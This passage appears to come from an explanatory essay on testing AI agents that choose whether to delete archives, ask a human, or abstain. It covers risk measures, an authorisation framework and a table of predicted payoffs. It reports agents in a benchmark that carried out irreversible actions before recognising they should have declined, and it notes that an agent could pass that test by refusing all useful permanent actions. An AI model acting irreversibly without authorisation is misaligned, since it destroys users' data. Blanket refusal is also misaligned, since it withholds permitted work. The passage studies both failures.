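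Counting the benefit to later cases avoids one kind of short-sightedness, but the default measure of risk treats all mistakes equally. If CARE handled the archives, it would be wrong only 0.01% of the time if it deleted them all, so a tolerance of 1% would allow it to do so without asking. With a tolerance of 0.001%, it would have to send nine in ten archives to a human if it couldn't tell them apart. These results would be the same whatever the size of the loss, unless the designer chose a measure of risk that included losses.

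CARE also assumes that the human is always right, so one answer settles each case. Its guarantee therefore does not extend to the office agent's user, who is wrong one time in five.

### Testing for rare and costly mistakes

A test could treat severe harm separately from average performance, and *Proactive Service Agents* proposes the same separation for the agent's decision. In its framework, the agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, but only in ways that the user has authorised and that stay within a bound on severe risk. Permission must come from a verified event, so an agent can't infer from a user's past behaviour that it may delete an archive. The framework does not establish how well any existing assistant would respect such a bound.

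Some benchmarks do include irreversible actions. Wang and colleagues cite *AgentAbstain* (2026), in which agents carried out an irreversible action and only then recognised that they should have declined. It tests whether agents know when not to act, which is related to knowing when to ask. An agent could pass such a test by refusing every action that looked permanent, but it would then also refuse useful ones, such as deleting files to free disk space.

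A test can reveal the one-step error only if the loss depends on what the user wants, the answers can be wrong, and the agent knows roughly how rare the dangerous case is. It doesn't require tens of thousands of ordinary cases, because a researcher could test the agent on 1,000 unneeded archives and 1,000 irreplaceable ones, without telling it about this mixture, and then weight the results by 0.9999 and 0.0001 respectively.

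| Agent | Irreplaceable archives lost, per 1,000 | Unneeded archives kept, per 1,000 | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deletes or asks | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Asks once and obeys | 200 | 200 | 0.775 |
| One-step agent | 1,000 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Best plan | about 62 | almost none | 0.977 |

These are predictions from the archive example, not measurements. Without the weights, the agent that never deletes anything would rank first, although it is the least useful of the four.
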